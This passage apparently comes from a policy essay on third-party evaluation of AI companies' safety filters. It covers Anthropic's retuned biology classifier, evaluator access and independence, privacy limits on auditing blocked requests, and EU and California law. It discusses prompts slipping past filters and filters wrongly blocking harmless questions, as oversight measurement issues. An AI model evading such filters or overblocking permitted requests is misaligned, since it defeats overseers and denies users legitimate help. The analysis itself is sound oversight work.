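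Critics complained that OpenAI had promised more. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

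Slack messages could be relevant to a filter too. If Anthropic's engineers had discussed whether to loosen the biology filter by raising its threshold or by retraining it, their messages would explain the 85% fall better than any number of test questions about proteins. They might also show how many more requests the team expected the filter to miss and whether anyone objected.

But none of OpenAI's four assessments seems to include the filter customers encounter. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the work under alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and the passage Mowshowitz quotes limits the first assessments to safeguards "during training and internal use". At Anthropic, Faculty is the most likely to examine the customer filter. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Faculty's work will include testing model safeguards. That testing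 could be limited to looking for jailbreaks, in which case harmless requests would again go uncounted.

It is also too early to judge these programmes by their results. Transluce's six weeks end in January 2027 at the earliest, and Transluce plans a fuller assessment after that. Apollo's four months can't end before mid-March.

### What the companies want to protect

Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. A Reuters article published by NDTV reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said that the same information can be both valuable intellectual property and evidence of a model's risks.

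That conflict is smaller for filters than for models. An evaluator could publish both error rates for a new biology filter without revealing how Anthropic trained Fable, and could give only Anthropic the prompts that got past the filter.

Privacy is a harder problem, because the most efficient way to measure false positives is to read a sample of blocked requests, and METR's access excludes customer data. The restriction is understandable, since a blocked question about symptoms may reveal someone's illness. But even the evaluator with the widest access may therefore be unable to check Anthropic's claim that safeguards trigger in "less than 5%" of sessions, or work out how many of those blocks were mistakes.

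There are partial solutions. Anthropic could ask users for permission to share their blocked requests, although people who agree may ask different questions from those who refuse. Alternatively, its staff could remove personal details from a random sample before the evaluators read it. The evaluators would need to choose the sample themselves, for example by request number, so that the company couldn't leave out embarrassing cases.

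### Who chooses the evaluators

In all these arrangements, the company chooses who examines it. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if the contract guarantees editorial control. On 18 September, more than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter proposing minimum conditions, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Under the proposal, AI companies would not own or govern their evaluators or have other significant business with them, and no payment would depend on the findings.

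Accenture seems to fail the condition on other business. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced a multi-year commercial partnership under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use Claude. Accenture also sells Claude-based services, so it has an interest in Claude's reputation. Anthropic is paying directly for Accenture's evaluation work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic agrees that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

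The nonprofits have fewer financial ties. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Critics still question METR's independence, and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has pointed to its connections with Anthropic's investors and staff. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, and he thinks its work with OpenAI looks much like contract work.

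Evaluator bias is easier to limit in tests of filters than in many other evaluations. Each prompt is recorded as blocked or not, so two evaluators who send the same prompts to the same version of a filter should get almost the same counts. Bias is more likely to affect which prompts an evaluator chooses and which ones they label harmless. An evaluator could reduce it by making both decisions before the test and having reviewers whom the company didn't choose label a sample of the prompts. If those reviewers called 30% of the evaluator's "forbidden" prompts harmless, readers would know that the reported error rates depend heavily on the evaluator's definitions.

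### Whether the law covers a retuned filter

No law requires companies to accept these evaluators. Both companies link their programmes to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which they accepted outside evaluation. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's description of that commitment as covering "independent assessments of our safety controls". A filter is a safety control, so that description would include filters.

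The EU's AI Act legally requires documentation, transparency and monitoring after release for general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice adds measures on reporting updates. Abraham and Bucknall point out that these duties apply mainly to the model, while much of what users experience depends on the system around it. The rules also leave "material" change largely undefined. The European Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold based on computing power, but it applies mainly to fine-tuning.

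Anthropic's August update retrained a separate classifier and needed no change to Fable's weights, so a threshold for fine-tuning the model wouldn't cover it. A regulator could still argue that the update was material. Anthropic had described the biology filter as a main protection against a potentially catastrophic risk, and a large change to it might alter that risk even if the model stayed the same. A company could answer that the new filter was just as safe, and the regulator would then need the miss rates to check.

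The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. The right covers only services that the European Commission has designated, so it wouldn't help someone studying a filter on a developer API. On a designated service, researchers might be able to request weekly counts of blocks by subject, which could show when the filter changed. But the right to request data doesn't clearly include running new prompts through an old filter.

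California's law on frontier AI requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. It defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so a new classifier around the same model doesn't obviously count as a modified version. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. If a company promised in its framework to test every filter change for missed requests, the state could enforce that promise, but the company decides whether to make it.
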